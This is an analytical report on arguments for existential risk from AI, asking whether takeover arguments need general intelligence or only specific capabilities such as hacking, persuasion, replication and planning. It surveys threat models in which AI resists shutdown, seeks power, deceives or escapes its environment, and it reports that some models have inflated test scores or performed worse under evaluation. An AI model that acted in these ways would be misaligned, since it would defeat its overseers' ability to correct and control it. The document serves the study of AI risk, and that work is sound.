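# Restating AI risk arguments in terms of specific dangerous capabilities

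## What the standard arguments say and where they use general intelligence

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. One of the oldest arguments for taking it seriously comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) start from this passage in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, where they reconstruct what they call the standard argument for existential risk from AI.

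Good defined his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. A machine that was superb at designing machines but hopeless at law or poetry would seem to start the same loop. Much of the later literature also assumes general intelligence in a premise but relies on a particular ability in its reasoning. If that ability is enough, a catastrophe could happen without any machine that matches people across the board, and it could happen sooner. Otherwise, warnings about more limited systems rely on an argument that applies only to a more general machine.

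### Takeover, gradual loss of control and misuse

Takeover means that AI systems seize lasting control from humanity against its will. The usual account starts with a goal that the designers specified slightly wrongly. The system seeks more money, more computing power and protection from being switched off, because these make almost any goal easier to reach. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. People try to intervene but fail because the system is too capable.

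In a gradual loss of control, companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, usually for sensible reasons. Humans lose influence over their own institutions until they cannot get it back, without any AI seizing power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly distinguishes between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks.

In a misuse case, a person intends the harm. The argument depends on uplift, which is how much more likely that person is to succeed at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other tools available. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system built to find therapeutic molecules, which researchers repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. That system was specialized, but the paper notes that takeover scenarios, in which AI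 pursues goals of its own, typically assume artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence. The takeover argument is therefore the one that most needs restating in terms of specific capabilities.

### The takeover argument in four premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070. (1) It will become possible and affordable to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which excel at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. (2) There will be strong incentives to build them. (3) Systems that would never seek unintended power will be much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy. (4) Some deployed systems will seek such power with high impact, for which Carlsmith suggests a marker of more than a trillion dollars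 of damage. (5) This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. (6) This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six claims are true at about 5 per cent in 2021, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

For testing how much depends on generality, four premises are enough.

| Premise | Claim | Where general intelligence usually comes in |
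|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developers will build AI systems able to win significant real-world power. | A system that exceeds humans in almost every field exceeds them in the fields that bring power. |
| Motive | Some such systems will have reason to seek power that nobody meant them to have. | A highly intelligent system works out that power would serve its goal. |
| Correction | People will not find and fix the fault in time. | The system foresees attempts to change it or shut it down, and resists them. |
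| Success | A bid for power by such systems would succeed and last. | The system outdoes its human opponents in strategy, speed and persuasion. |

The capability premise covers Carlsmith's first two claims, and the motive premise covers the next two. His fifth claim covers both correction and success, which are worth separating because a system may escape notice for a long time and still lose once people notice it. The sixth claim, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is a value judgement and does not depend on how general the systems are.

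Each premise supposes that the earlier ones hold. Write C for capability, M for motive, R for the failure to repair the fault in time, and S for success. The probability of a takeover by this path is then

P(C) × P(M | C) × P(R | C, M) × P(S | C, M, R)

where the upright bar means "given that". A change to the first premise runs through all the rest. Lower the bar from superintelligence to a few strong skills, and P(C) goes up, since weaker systems are easier to build. But the later terms now concern weaker systems as well, and the last of them may fall by more than the first has risen. Carlsmith, who deliberately sets his bar below AGI, admits that it lets in some systems that might not be all that threatening, even in aggregate.

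### AGI, superintelligence and why many writers avoid the words

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, competence at most cognitive tasks that humans can do. Published definitions vary in strictness. Swoboda and colleagues require good performance across a wide range of tasks, while *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes AI that matches or exceeds human-level intelligence across different domains. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

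Carlsmith uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". He observes that people use "AGI" to mean human-level AI, a human-like ability to learn, a certain method of building systems, or sometimes just "the big AI thing". "Superintelligence" is clearer, but it may set a higher bar than the danger requires. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung thinks it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity while superior only in some strategically important domains.

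*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, adds several practical complaints. Terms like AGI carry cultural baggage and sound like science fiction to many policymakers. They are also hard to measure. For example, an exam designed for human lawyers may reveal little about a machine that passes it. People may also keep treating "real AGI" as something still to come, and never as a system already in use. The complaint most relevant to the risk arguments is that dangerous capabilities can appear in systems that are not fully general, so a rule or warning tied to AGI would miss them. The review also gives reasons to keep the term. AI companies say they aim to build AGI, and the public needs a name for that aim in order to debate it.

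Some writers instead describe AI by its effects, using terms such as "transformative AI" and "prepotent AI". Transformative AI brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Prepotent AI changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of humans could stop it.

### Three senses of generality

Part of the trouble is that "general" can mean at least three things: breadth (having many skills), learning (being able to acquire new ones), and combination (being able to use skills from different fields in one plan). This division is a working tool for this report, and none of the writers cited draws it in this form.

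Carlsmith comes close on the first two when he objects that the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow AI" blurs the difference between being able to learn a task and being able to do it. Drexler (2019) makes the same objection at greater length in *Reframing Superintelligence*. People call a child intelligent for how well it learns and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. The two abilities normally go together in humans, but an expert whom a drug had left unable to form long-term memories might still solve hard problems brilliantly.

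AI developers routinely make this separation. They train a system and can then release a fixed version, which performs without further learning. The rewards that shaped its behaviour in training play no part in its performance. Developers can also pool the experience of many copies, train on all of it, and release the improved version as a download. The separation is somewhat less clean than it was in 2019, since language models with fixed internal settings can pick up a new task from instructions and examples while they run. It still matters for the capability premise, because a fixed system that lacks a skill will usually go on lacking it until someone trains a new version, whereas a system that keeps learning in use might gain the skill between safety tests.

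The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a chess computer that illustrates combination. Its goal is to maximise its performance at chess. It works out that more computing power, a supply of electricity and its own survival would all help, and it might go on to study its opponents' psychology. In discussing this example, Müller and Cannon point out that an actual chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. The danger in the example comes from combining knowledge of chess, electricity and psychology in one plan, since even great skill at chess is harmless by itself.

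The abilities don't have to be combined inside one machine. Carlsmith allows an advanced system to consist of many smaller ones interacting. Drexler describes AI services that each deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, with breadth belonging to the whole collection. Evidence that AI can do many things therefore shows breadth, but leaves open whether any one system, or any collection of them, can combine those abilities.

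### The restatement test

The restatement test is to replace "general intelligence" in a premise with the specific ability that the inference uses, then check whether the premise still has support. Carlsmith suggests a similar substitution in a footnote, where he tells readers who dislike the word "intelligence" to substitute cognitive abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) recasts Bostrom's argument in terms of narrow tasks, because performance on them is better specified and so easier to assess. Restatement can weaken an argument as well as rescue it, and here the paper concludes against Bostrom, arguing that the difficulty of improving performance on the particular tasks involved limits the prospect of an intelligence explosion.

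The claim "a superintelligence could break any defence" rests largely on the definition of superintelligence. Attacking computers is a domain of interest, so by Bostrom's definition a superintelligence would almost certainly be far better at it than humans are. It still might not break every defence, because some defences may hold against every attacker. The claim can be made more specific by describing how a system would get past a defence. One way is through flaws in software, and the claim then becomes "a system finds and uses software flaws faster than defenders repair them".

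An evaluator can test that by giving the system real software, timing how long it takes to get from a first look to a working attack, and comparing this with the time maintainers need to write a fix and get it installed. The result may well differ between a web browser that updates itself overnight and a water plant controller that nobody has updated for ten years. It may also change if defenders first use the same system to look for flaws. The original sentence included none of these details, and no result could have counted against it.

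The new sentence covers less than the old one because it concerns a single route. A system that failed the test might still get in by talking an employee out of a password. The older, vaguer sentence included that route and others that nobody has thought of yet. Lawmakers face the same problem. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could position nuclear weapons in space without technically putting them in orbit. A failed restatement counts against one version of a premise, and the premise itself is in doubt only when restatements fail across the routes that look most likely. A pass doesn't prove very much on its own either, because the ability to break into computers is not enough for lasting control over humanity. The success premise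 still needs separate support.

### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning halfway

Müller and Cannon think that the standard argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their version, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that the first premise needs a greater degree of human-like general intelligence, while the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If both premises used the general sense, the machine could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do. With the instrumental sense in both, it would never leave its task, like a chess program. Müller and Cannon grant that highly capable instrumental AI could cause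 very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence suffices throughout the argument. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can consider a different goal, but it needs a standard for choosing between them. Its standard is the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its old goal. Häggström identifies one case in which the argument would fail: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act accordingly. He is sceptical of that combination. Dung likewise holds that a system could give the best answers to moral questions and have no motive to act on them.

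The reply is persuasive about goals but settles less about generality than it seems to. Häggström treats all intelligence as instrumental, and the superintelligent machine in his examples can think about anything a human can. The chess program can't step outside its task and bring in whatever else might help, an ability close to what combination means. Häggström gives good reason to think that a very general system need not be moral. But this doesn't change the case for the capability premise, since a system too limited to look beyond its task might never become dangerous enough for its goals to matter.

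## Defining dangerous AI by its effects

The terms "transformative AI" and "prepotent AI" define AI by its effects on the world, without specifying how it produces them. People can therefore use the terms without first deciding how general a system must be.

### Transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make AI risk a priority, and wanted to know how large the effects of AI could be. He chose these two revolutions for comparison because he judged them the most significant developments in history.

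Karnofsky thought that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI can meet it in any of three ways:

- **Science:** it could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- **Jobs:** it could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of total wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
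- **AI-centred technology:** it could drive the transition itself, for example as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A machine with human-level general intelligence would probably qualify under the jobs item. But a system could also qualify by being very good in a few fields, even if it lacked many other human abilities. Karnofsky imagines AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did.

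The detailed definition is less purely about effects than the rough one. Its jobs item describes what a system can do and at what price, which an economist could check before the economy had changed. Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though he noted that neither strictly implies the other. This expectation could turn out wrong if, for example, governments stopped firms from using the systems.

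Open Philanthropy later published a clarification because many readers were confusing the term with the "4th industrial revolution" of business conferences, a much smaller change. On six measures of human empowerment and well-being, the original industrial revolution was followed by far more change than the Black Death or the two world wars. The clarification also allows for a long delay between cause and effect. The industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been nearly guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. AI could likewise make a transformation inevitable while economic statistics still look ordinary.

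### Levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, like the term "transformative AI" but think people use it too loosely. They start from "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. They then distinguish three levels of transformative AI by how broad the change is (how many parts of life it affects) and how extreme it is (how large it is).

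Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could do the same and also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, making it comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" therefore corresponds to the radical level and means much more than the middle level of the same name. Below, "transformative AI" on its own has Karnofsky's meaning.

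Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI could reach the narrow level through wider use of surveillance or drone swarms, without further technical advances. They also thought that radical transformation could come from many separate services that together did most economically relevant tasks. No single invention clearly caused the industrial revolution, and historically such changes have come from clusters of technologies working together. A very broad effect therefore doesn't prove that any one system behind it was broad.

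The levels of transformation do not have to occur in order. Steam power started small and led to radical change. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead directly to anything broader. If radical transformation came first, governments would have no smaller transformation to learn from.

All three definitions refer to the *potential* for change, because nobody can be sure beforehand what a technology will do. This makes the terms usable in advance, but it also weakens them, because two people can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about its potential.

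### Prepotent AI

Transformation can be welcome, and people can sometimes reverse it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wanted a term for the cases where they can't. They call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat in a way that meets two conditions:

- **"At least as impactful as humanity":** the effects would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
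- **"Unstoppable to humanity":** no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that it should end. Changing the form that the transformation takes does not count as stopping it.

Critch and Krueger say that transformative AI corresponds roughly to the impact condition alone. Read literally, the condition is stricter than Karnofsky's definition, because it compares AI's impact with all of human history, whereas his definition compares it with a single revolution.

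The paper defines "misaligned prepotent AI", or equivalently "unsurvivable AI", as prepotent AI whose deployment would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans. All unsurvivable AI is prepotent, and all prepotent AI is transformative.

| Category | What deployment brings about | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative | A highly significant change to humanity's habitat | Perhaps stop or reverse it |
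| Prepotent | A change at least as large as humanity's own, which nobody can stop | Perhaps steer it |
| Unsurvivable | Conditions in which the human species cannot survive | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

The nesting fixes the order of events. If T is the time at which AI of each kind is first in use, then

T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(unsurvivable)

The times can coincide, and the later events may never happen. A system can also cross a threshold after its release. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a group runs a powerful system that lacks one key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that provides this ability, and the system learns about the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system, and a safety test at release would not have found one.

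Critch and Krueger define misalignment in terms of human survival because extinction is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. Under their definition, an AI that seized permanent control and kept every human alive in captivity would be prepotent but not "misaligned", although most people who worry about takeover would still call that outcome a catastrophe.

### Three routes that might not need general intelligence

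Critch and Krueger introduced the new term partly to avoid starting from superintelligence. They argue that AI could be an existential risk without having every ability in Bostrom's definition. They also observe that his arguments for why a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to assume something like a rational agent pursuing goals. They prefer to look for "minimum viable existential risks", specific sets of capabilities that could each be enough to pose an existential risk, and they suggest three such sets.

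*Technological autonomy* is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new research and engineering. Such AI might build prepotent systems, so automated research is one route to the danger. It might also expand its own activity until humans could not contend with it, much as other animals could not contend with human industry. This example does little to show that limited systems are dangerous. A system that outdid all of those people would already have great breadth, and probably combination as well, since engineering projects draw on many fields at once.

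*Replication speed* is an AI's ability to copy itself and use up the Earth's resources faster than civilisation can react. Critch and Krueger compare such an AI to a virus that destroys a large organism. The virus takes cells apart for material to make more viruses, and the host dies as a side effect. The virus can do this without being more intelligent than its host in any natural sense, because it only has to get past the immune system, which is a problem in one domain.

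The virus example shows that something can destroy a far more intelligent opponent without having general intelligence or wanting anything. It is weaker evidence about machines, because every cell already contains the equipment a virus needs to copy itself, whereas AI that consumed the Earth's resources would need mines, factories, power stations and transport. It would need many skills to run these itself, unless humans had already automated them. A computer worm is closer to the virus because it spreads over machines that people have already built, but a worm that filled all the world's computers would still use only a small part of the Earth's resources. The ability AI would need to consume those resources therefore depends on how much of the economy is already automated.

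*Social acumen* is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger point out that Hitler's speech and writing, at a time of geopolitical unrest, did much to bring about the Holocaust. This shows how much harm persuasion can lead to, but Hitler also commanded a party, a state and an army, and other countries defeated him. An AI would have to keep its control despite opponents who had seen what it was doing, and the example is not evidence that persuasion alone would be enough.

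Critch and Krueger present the routes as possible in principle, and the virus example is enough to support that claim. They do not show that a system with only one of these abilities would be prepotent if people were trying to stop it.

### Four hard cases

Electricity changed almost every part of life, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank it below the industrial revolution because it did not by itself produce a comparable break in human well-being. It would therefore not meet Karnofsky's rough definition or the impact condition for prepotence. The unstoppable condition is harder to apply. People could close every power station if everyone agreed, but very many would die, because health care and trade depend on electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count the change as practically irreversible for this reason. Critch and Krueger, however, ask only whether people have the ability to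 stop a change, and they set no limit on how much harm stopping it may do.

The consequences of shutting a system down matter more for **an automated economy**. Suppose AI systems run the farms, the power grid, freight and payments, nobody owns the whole, and few people remember how to do the work. Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, so the whole economy could be prepotent even if each part was quite limited. If people could still shut it down but would then starve, it is prepotent only if a ruinous option doesn't count as a real ability. If the machines also repaired and guarded their own power supply, it would be prepotent whether or not ruinous options count. Even then it might not be harmful, since it could feed everyone very well for centuries.

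Nuclear arsenals are not prepotent while they sit unused. The unstoppable condition applies only if humans could not stop a technology even if they all agreed to, and people who all agreed could dismantle every warhead. The nuclear powers have not agreed to do so. By assuming unanimity, Critch and Krueger leave politics out of the definition, though politics may be one of the likelier reasons for a failure to stop dangerous AI. If every government could switch off its AI system but none would while its rivals kept theirs running, those systems would not be prepotent, however much damage they did.

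An engineered pathogen could in principle meet both conditions without any intelligence. A pathogen is not AI, but an AI system that designed one might count as prepotent. Critch and Krueger deliberately leave open what it means for a system to "bring about" an outcome. If system A builds system B, and B makes the Earth unsurvivable, they do not decide whether A did so too. If A did, and if the same holds when a human acts as the intermediary, then a specialised biology program that a terrorist had used to design such a pathogen would be prepotent AI, even while it ran on a server that anyone could unplug.

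Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses resemble power-seeking AI more than nuclear contamination does, because they are built to replicate. But he thinks they lack the agency and intelligence that his argument is about. Critch and Krueger do not make this distinction, so their term "prepotent AI" can cover misuse, accidents and takeover. Evidence that some AI could be prepotent would not by itself support the takeover argument, since that AI might be the biology program.

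### Whether the definitions assume what they should prove

Carlsmith grants that AI which disempowered all of humanity would be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. But he objects that this transformation is what he wants to forecast, and calls it "the result, not the cause". Similarly, defining a lethal dose as a dose that kills is valid, but it doesn't tell a doctor which substances are poisonous or how much of them a patient can take.

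Prepotence has the same problem. "Unsurvivable AI would end human life" is true by definition, and "prepotent AI is dangerous" is nearly so, because nobody could correct an unstoppable change that turned out badly. Critch and Krueger do make one substantive claim, which they call the human fragility argument. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would kill us, so an arbitrary prepotent system probably would too, just as an arbitrary planet would.

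However, developers do not choose systems arbitrarily, and they have strong reasons to avoid building ones that would kill them. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, and they decline to estimate it. The argument is a good reason for caution with any unstoppable change, but it does not establish how likely such a change is.

The missing step is easier to see when the ability and the effect are kept apart. Let K be a capability profile, the set of things a system can do and how well it does each. The probability of extinction by way of K is then

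P(K) × P(prepotent | K) × P(unsurvivable | K, prepotent)

The fragility argument concerns the last factor. Most of the dispute about general intelligence belongs to the middle factor, the probability that systems with these particular abilities would be unstoppable. If "prepotent AI" replaces K, the middle factor becomes 1 by definition, and all the doubt it contained moves into the first factor, which is now the probability that anyone builds prepotent AI. A sceptic who thinks that no amount of persuasion could make nations surrender their resources can accept that prepotent AI would be dangerous but deny that a very persuasive AI would be prepotent.

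To claim that "someone will build prepotent AI" is to assert the capability premise and much of the success premise of the four-premise takeover argument. The claim leaves out motive, because a side effect can be unstoppable without one. This is useful for describing accidents, but anyone arguing that AI will take over still has to explain why it would behave this way. Carlsmith says one could talk directly about AI systems that cause catastrophes, without mentioning agency or objectives, but would then have to explain why anyone should expect such systems. His own term, APS systems, names abilities that are meant to help explain this.

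Effects-based terms are still useful despite this objection, because they have uses other than proving that a catastrophe is likely. One is to allow for unforeseen routes to the same effects. As *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out, nobody can be sure of having listed every dangerous capability in advance, and trying to make the list complete may be futile. For example, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone guessed that offline reinforcement learning, which trains decision-making systems on stored records, and large language models might bring about broad transformation. Language models have since driven most of the progress. A definition tied to offline reinforcement learning would now look strange, but the three levels still apply.

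Defining AI by its effects also helps with forecasting. In 2016 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 per cent, and said the large number of possible paths to it was important to his view. If he had forecast only human-level AI, he would have had to leave out some of those paths.

The terms are also useful for planning. A finance ministry worried about losing income tax revenue does not need to know which kind of AI replaced the workers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that people who think human-level AI is centuries away, or impossible, may still be willing to discuss very large effects from less capable AI.

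The same terms are much less help to someone deciding whether to release a particular system. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that people may be able to identify an AI system as transformative only after it has spread through the economy. For prepotent AI that would be too late, and Critch and Krueger list failure to recognise prepotence before deployment as one of the ways a catastrophe could start. A tester can measure whether a new model finds software flaws or designs working experiments, but not what it will do to the Earth. A safety rule therefore has to name abilities, even if its purpose is to prevent an effect.

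### What "transformative AI" means in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers, many of them economists, use "transformative AI" for both causes and results. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set out nine challenges for their field, including growth, income distribution and safety risks. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) to at least three to five times the historical rate. This definition by effects is more precise than a comparison with the industrial revolution, but statisticians could confirm that AI had met it only after the growth had happened.

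The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, defined transformative AI quite differently, by its abilities, at a conference they organised in September 2025. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they say they asked participants to assume the existence of AI like a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They explain it as millions of systems, each at least as able as the most brilliant people in almost every kind of thinking, and at least ten times as fast. This is very close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

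According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary of one conference paper, the economist Ben Jones found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would still slow innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. A "country of geniuses" might therefore transform the economy more slowly than the phrase suggests. Calling it "transformative AI" from the start assumes an answer to one of the conference's questions.

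*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI more strictly, as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Karnofsky's jobs criterion required only a majority of jobs, or half of wages. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) takes a looser view, treating AI as a general-purpose technology with parallels to the Industrial Revolution. This merges the two levels that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had separated.

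In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) separate AI's economic effects from their causes. Their model calculates growth, wages and unemployment from assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task and how far it replaces workers instead of helping them. In their modest scenario, the American economy in 2030 is 1.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario, it is 32 per cent larger and growing by 15 per cent a year. They use the phrase "transformative effects" only for this scenario. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and leave out catastrophic risks and rapid advances in robotics.

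A critic of this model can dispute how quickly firms will adopt AI without disputing what AI can do. That is hard when one word covers both adoption and capability. The model's extreme scenario also requires far less than general intelligence across the whole economy. In it, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and people still do the rest. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also published in September 2026, has a definition of transformative AI that this economy would not yet meet.

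## Defining dangerous AI by a bundle of capabilities

Several writers define dangerous AI by its capabilities, which testers can check before a developer releases a system. Their definitions differ in which capabilities they name and in whether a system needs all of them or only one to count as dangerous.

### Superpowers and crucial capabilities

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises their uses. Intelligence amplification lets the AI improve its own mind. Strategizing helps it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation can win human support or get the AI out of confinement. Hacking lets it steal money and hardware, technology research lets it develop weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity provides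 money for the rest.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that beat every individual hacker would not have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, working together with their own tools, could match it. A system could therefore lose a superpower just because its rivals improved. As with "prepotent AI", the definition already contains much of the success premise, and the hard part is showing that anyone will build such a system.

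Earlier in the same chapter, Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, so a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Listing superpowers partly avoids this objection, because each one is a skill at something that brings power. But Davis can still ask why we should expect a very intelligent machine to have any of them.

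In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala argues that people worry about superintelligence because it would have the abilities needed to take over the world, so they should also worry about an AI with only those abilities. He calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and thinks they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. He focuses on three that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

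Sotala thinks that how much of a crucial capability an AI needs to be dangerous depends on the harm in question and on people's defences. Besides world domination, he considers a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. A certain skill at designing pathogens might be enough for that in a world with poor disease surveillance, but not in one that could produce a vaccine within weeks. Access can also make up for a lack of ability. A person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war, and so could an equally intelligent AI that somebody had put in charge of it.

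### Carlsmith's APS systems

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system must have all three properties to meet Carlsmith's definition:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
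- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the wider environment.

The words "some set of tasks" distinguish APS systems from AGI. Carlsmith wants to pick out systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously as a route to disempowering humanity, and he doesn't think they need to match humans at everything. A more precise threshold, if he had to choose one, would be machines doing roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thinks the threat could arise without AI reaching that point. In 2021 he gave a probability of about 65 per cent that APS systems would be possible and affordable before 2070.

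An APS system needs only limited breadth, and Carlsmith does not require it to keep learning while in use. Combination is harder to do without, because a system needs a model that covers people, computers and institutions to foresee the effects of gaining power, and it has to use that model in its plans. Its knowledge can therefore hardly be narrow, even if its skills are specialised.

A system can meet the definition even if its objectives are short-term or change over time, and if it plans only some of the time. A system that only answers questions can also qualify.

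Carlsmith applies these tests to several existing systems. Thermostats do not plan. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is an agentic planner, because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. It lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board and so cannot predict what would happen if AlphaGo had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith thinks various self-driving cars also plan but lack strategic awareness. As he understands them, they combine a route map with short-term predictions of what will happen on the road.

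Carlsmith is less sure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. It carries out complex strategies over long periods, but perhaps without representing their long-term consequences. Language models are also hard to classify. A model like GPT-3 may write an excellent business plan when asked, but it counts as a planner only if it chooses its words to promote some objective, and it may not be possible to tell this from the text alone. If the model were connected to software that carries out its plans, the combined system could count as a planner, since he allows a planner to consist of parts that do not plan.

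He also warns against inferring one capability from another. People have often argued that an AI will need the abilities humans use for the same task, and he thinks this reasoning has a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little of the broad understanding that driving might have seemed to require. Evidence that an AI produces excellent military strategy would therefore not show that it is an APS system. Showing that would also require separate evidence that it plans and that it understands what power would do for it.

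### The nine capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing a model. They list nine, and say that there may be others:

- **Cyber-offence:** finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and evading detection once inside.
- **Deception:** making false statements believable, and keeping track of what to hide.
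- **Persuasion and manipulation:** shaping people's beliefs, and getting them to do things they otherwise would not.
- **Political strategy:** the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence.
- **Weapons acquisition:** getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
- **Long-horizon planning:** making plans with many dependent steps, in many fields, and adapting them to obstacles.
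- **AI development:** building new AI systems, or making existing ones better at dangerous tasks.
- **Situational awareness:** knowing that it is a model, and telling apart training, testing and real use.
- **Self-proliferation:** breaking out of its local environment, earning money, and using the money to run other AI systems.

Situational awareness differs from Carlsmith's strategic awareness. A model might recognise a safety test without understanding what it could do with more power.

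Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capability profile would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Extreme harm could mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model can therefore count as highly dangerous even if it is far from being able to take over the world.

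Because the rule assumes misuse or misalignment, it applies even to a model that has never misbehaved. Developers who want to release such a model need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that it will behave as intended. The rule sets how carefully they must handle the model, but doesn't establish whether the model has harmful motives. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, similarly holds that losing control of AI would require both strong capabilities and "propensities", tendencies to use those capabilities to take control.

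The rule does not specify which combinations of capabilities are "enough to cause extreme harm", so an evaluator who has scored a model on all nine capabilities must still work out whether a model with those scores could cause such harm. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities, and they call for research into which combinations are most dangerous.

The scores may also be wrong, so a measured profile is only an estimate of what the model can do. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models can inflate their scores on multiple-choice tests by using shortcuts, and that in some experiments they have done worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

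### Three capabilities to track instead of AGI

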